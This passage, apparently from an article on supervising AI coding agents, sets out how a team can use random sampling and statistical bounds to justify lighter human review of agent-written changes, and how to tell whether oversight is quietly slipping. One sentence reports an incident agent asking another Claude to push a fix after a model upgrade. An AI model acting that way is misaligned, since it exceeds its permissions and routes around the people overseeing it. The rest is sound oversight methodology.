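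This procedure is a reasoned proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. It resembles Anthropic's practice of reviewing a risk-weighted sample of automated approvals. Reviewers should find more faults per hour when the sample is weighted by risk, but the calculation below works only if every change is equally likely to be selected.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a related approach and reports that changes handled by Meta's automated system were reverted a third as often as other changes. But the system accepts only changes that appear low-risk, which would probably be reverted less often under human review too. Random sampling would avoid that bias.

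### What 300 clean samples show

If a share *p* of changes contain a serious fault, the chance that *n* independent changes contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault rate of 1% and 300 changes, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A team that finds no serious fault in 300 changes can therefore have 95% statistical confidence that the rate is below 1%. For *n* changes without a fault, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* reaches 3.

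This assumes that reviewers notice every serious fault. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so it doubles when they miss half.

| Changes reviewed, no serious fault found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every fault | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The shop could estimate *d* by putting old changes with known faults into the review queue and blocking them from merging. If reviewers caught 10 of 20, the best estimate would be 50%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 27%. At 27%, 300 clean reviews would support only the claim that the rate is below 3.7%.

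Even a low rate of serious faults can do a lot of harm. At 1,000 changes a month, a 1% rate means ten serious faults a month. The shop might accept ten faults that make order pages display badly, but not ten that leak addresses.

Small teams will struggle to collect enough evidence. With 20 changes of this class a week, the shop would need 15 weeks to review 300 under full approval, and 75 weeks if it sampled one in five. A new model could easily arrive before then and restart the count. The shop might then settle for 100 clean reviews and an upper bound of 3% on the fault rate, if it can tolerate that many faults, or keep having a person review every change.

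A team that tests many classes will also sometimes see one pass by chance. If 20 classes each had a true fault rate of 1%, about one of them would produce 300 changes without a fault. The team should choose the number of reviews in advance, and be more cautious when only one of many classes passes.

### Why the next changes may be different

Random selection lets a team draw conclusions about the changes it skipped last month, even if their faults came in clusters. Predicting next month's faults is harder, because agents' changes often share a cause. The same model may have written all of them, using the same instruction file and copying the same patterns from the code. If the instructions never mention that cancelled orders must stay visible until the refund arrives, 300 correct changes to other parts of the order pages are little evidence that the first change affecting cancelled orders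 will be correct.

Suppose the 300 changes came from ten large tasks, with 30 changes each. If a misunderstanding always spoiled a whole task, the team would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 26%. Even if the correlation between faults in the same task were only 0.1, the 300 changes would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.1), and the bound would be about 3.9%. A team should therefore spread its reviews over many tasks and report how many tasks they cover.

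This is also why the count should restart when the model changes or the instruction file gets a major rewrite. At Anthropic, the incident agent asked another Claude to push a fix after a model upgrade, and a good record under the old model would not have predicted that.

### Measuring whether people supervise less

The aim is for people to spend less time on each change without letting more faults through. Three measures together would show whether that is happening, but any one alone can be misleading.

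| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated comments per change | Human comments that make a point reviewers have made before | It falls if reviewers stop reading or stop commenting |
| Minutes of human attention per change | Planning, permission prompts, review, repairs and upkeep of rules | It falls if people approve without looking |
| Faults found after release per 100 changes | Reverts, quick fixes and features switched off within a fixed period, such as 60 days | It misses faults that nobody has noticed |

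Once the shop moves to sampling, it should count repeated comments only in the sampled changes. A count across all changes would fall simply because people were reading fewer of them. The shop should also compare only changes of the same class.

Suppose the team spends 12 minutes approving each of the 20 weekly changes, or 240 minutes a week. If it instead carefully reviewed a sample of four, it might spend 20 minutes on each and another 40 minutes maintaining the rules. That would take 120 minutes a week, half as much.

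Finding out whether quality had suffered would take longer. If 2% of changes had previously caused a fault after release, the shop would expect about five such faults in a quarter, or about ten if the rate doubled. Eight faults in a quarter could easily occur at either rate, so the shop would need several quarters of records, or would have to combine similar classes of change, before it could rule out a doubling.
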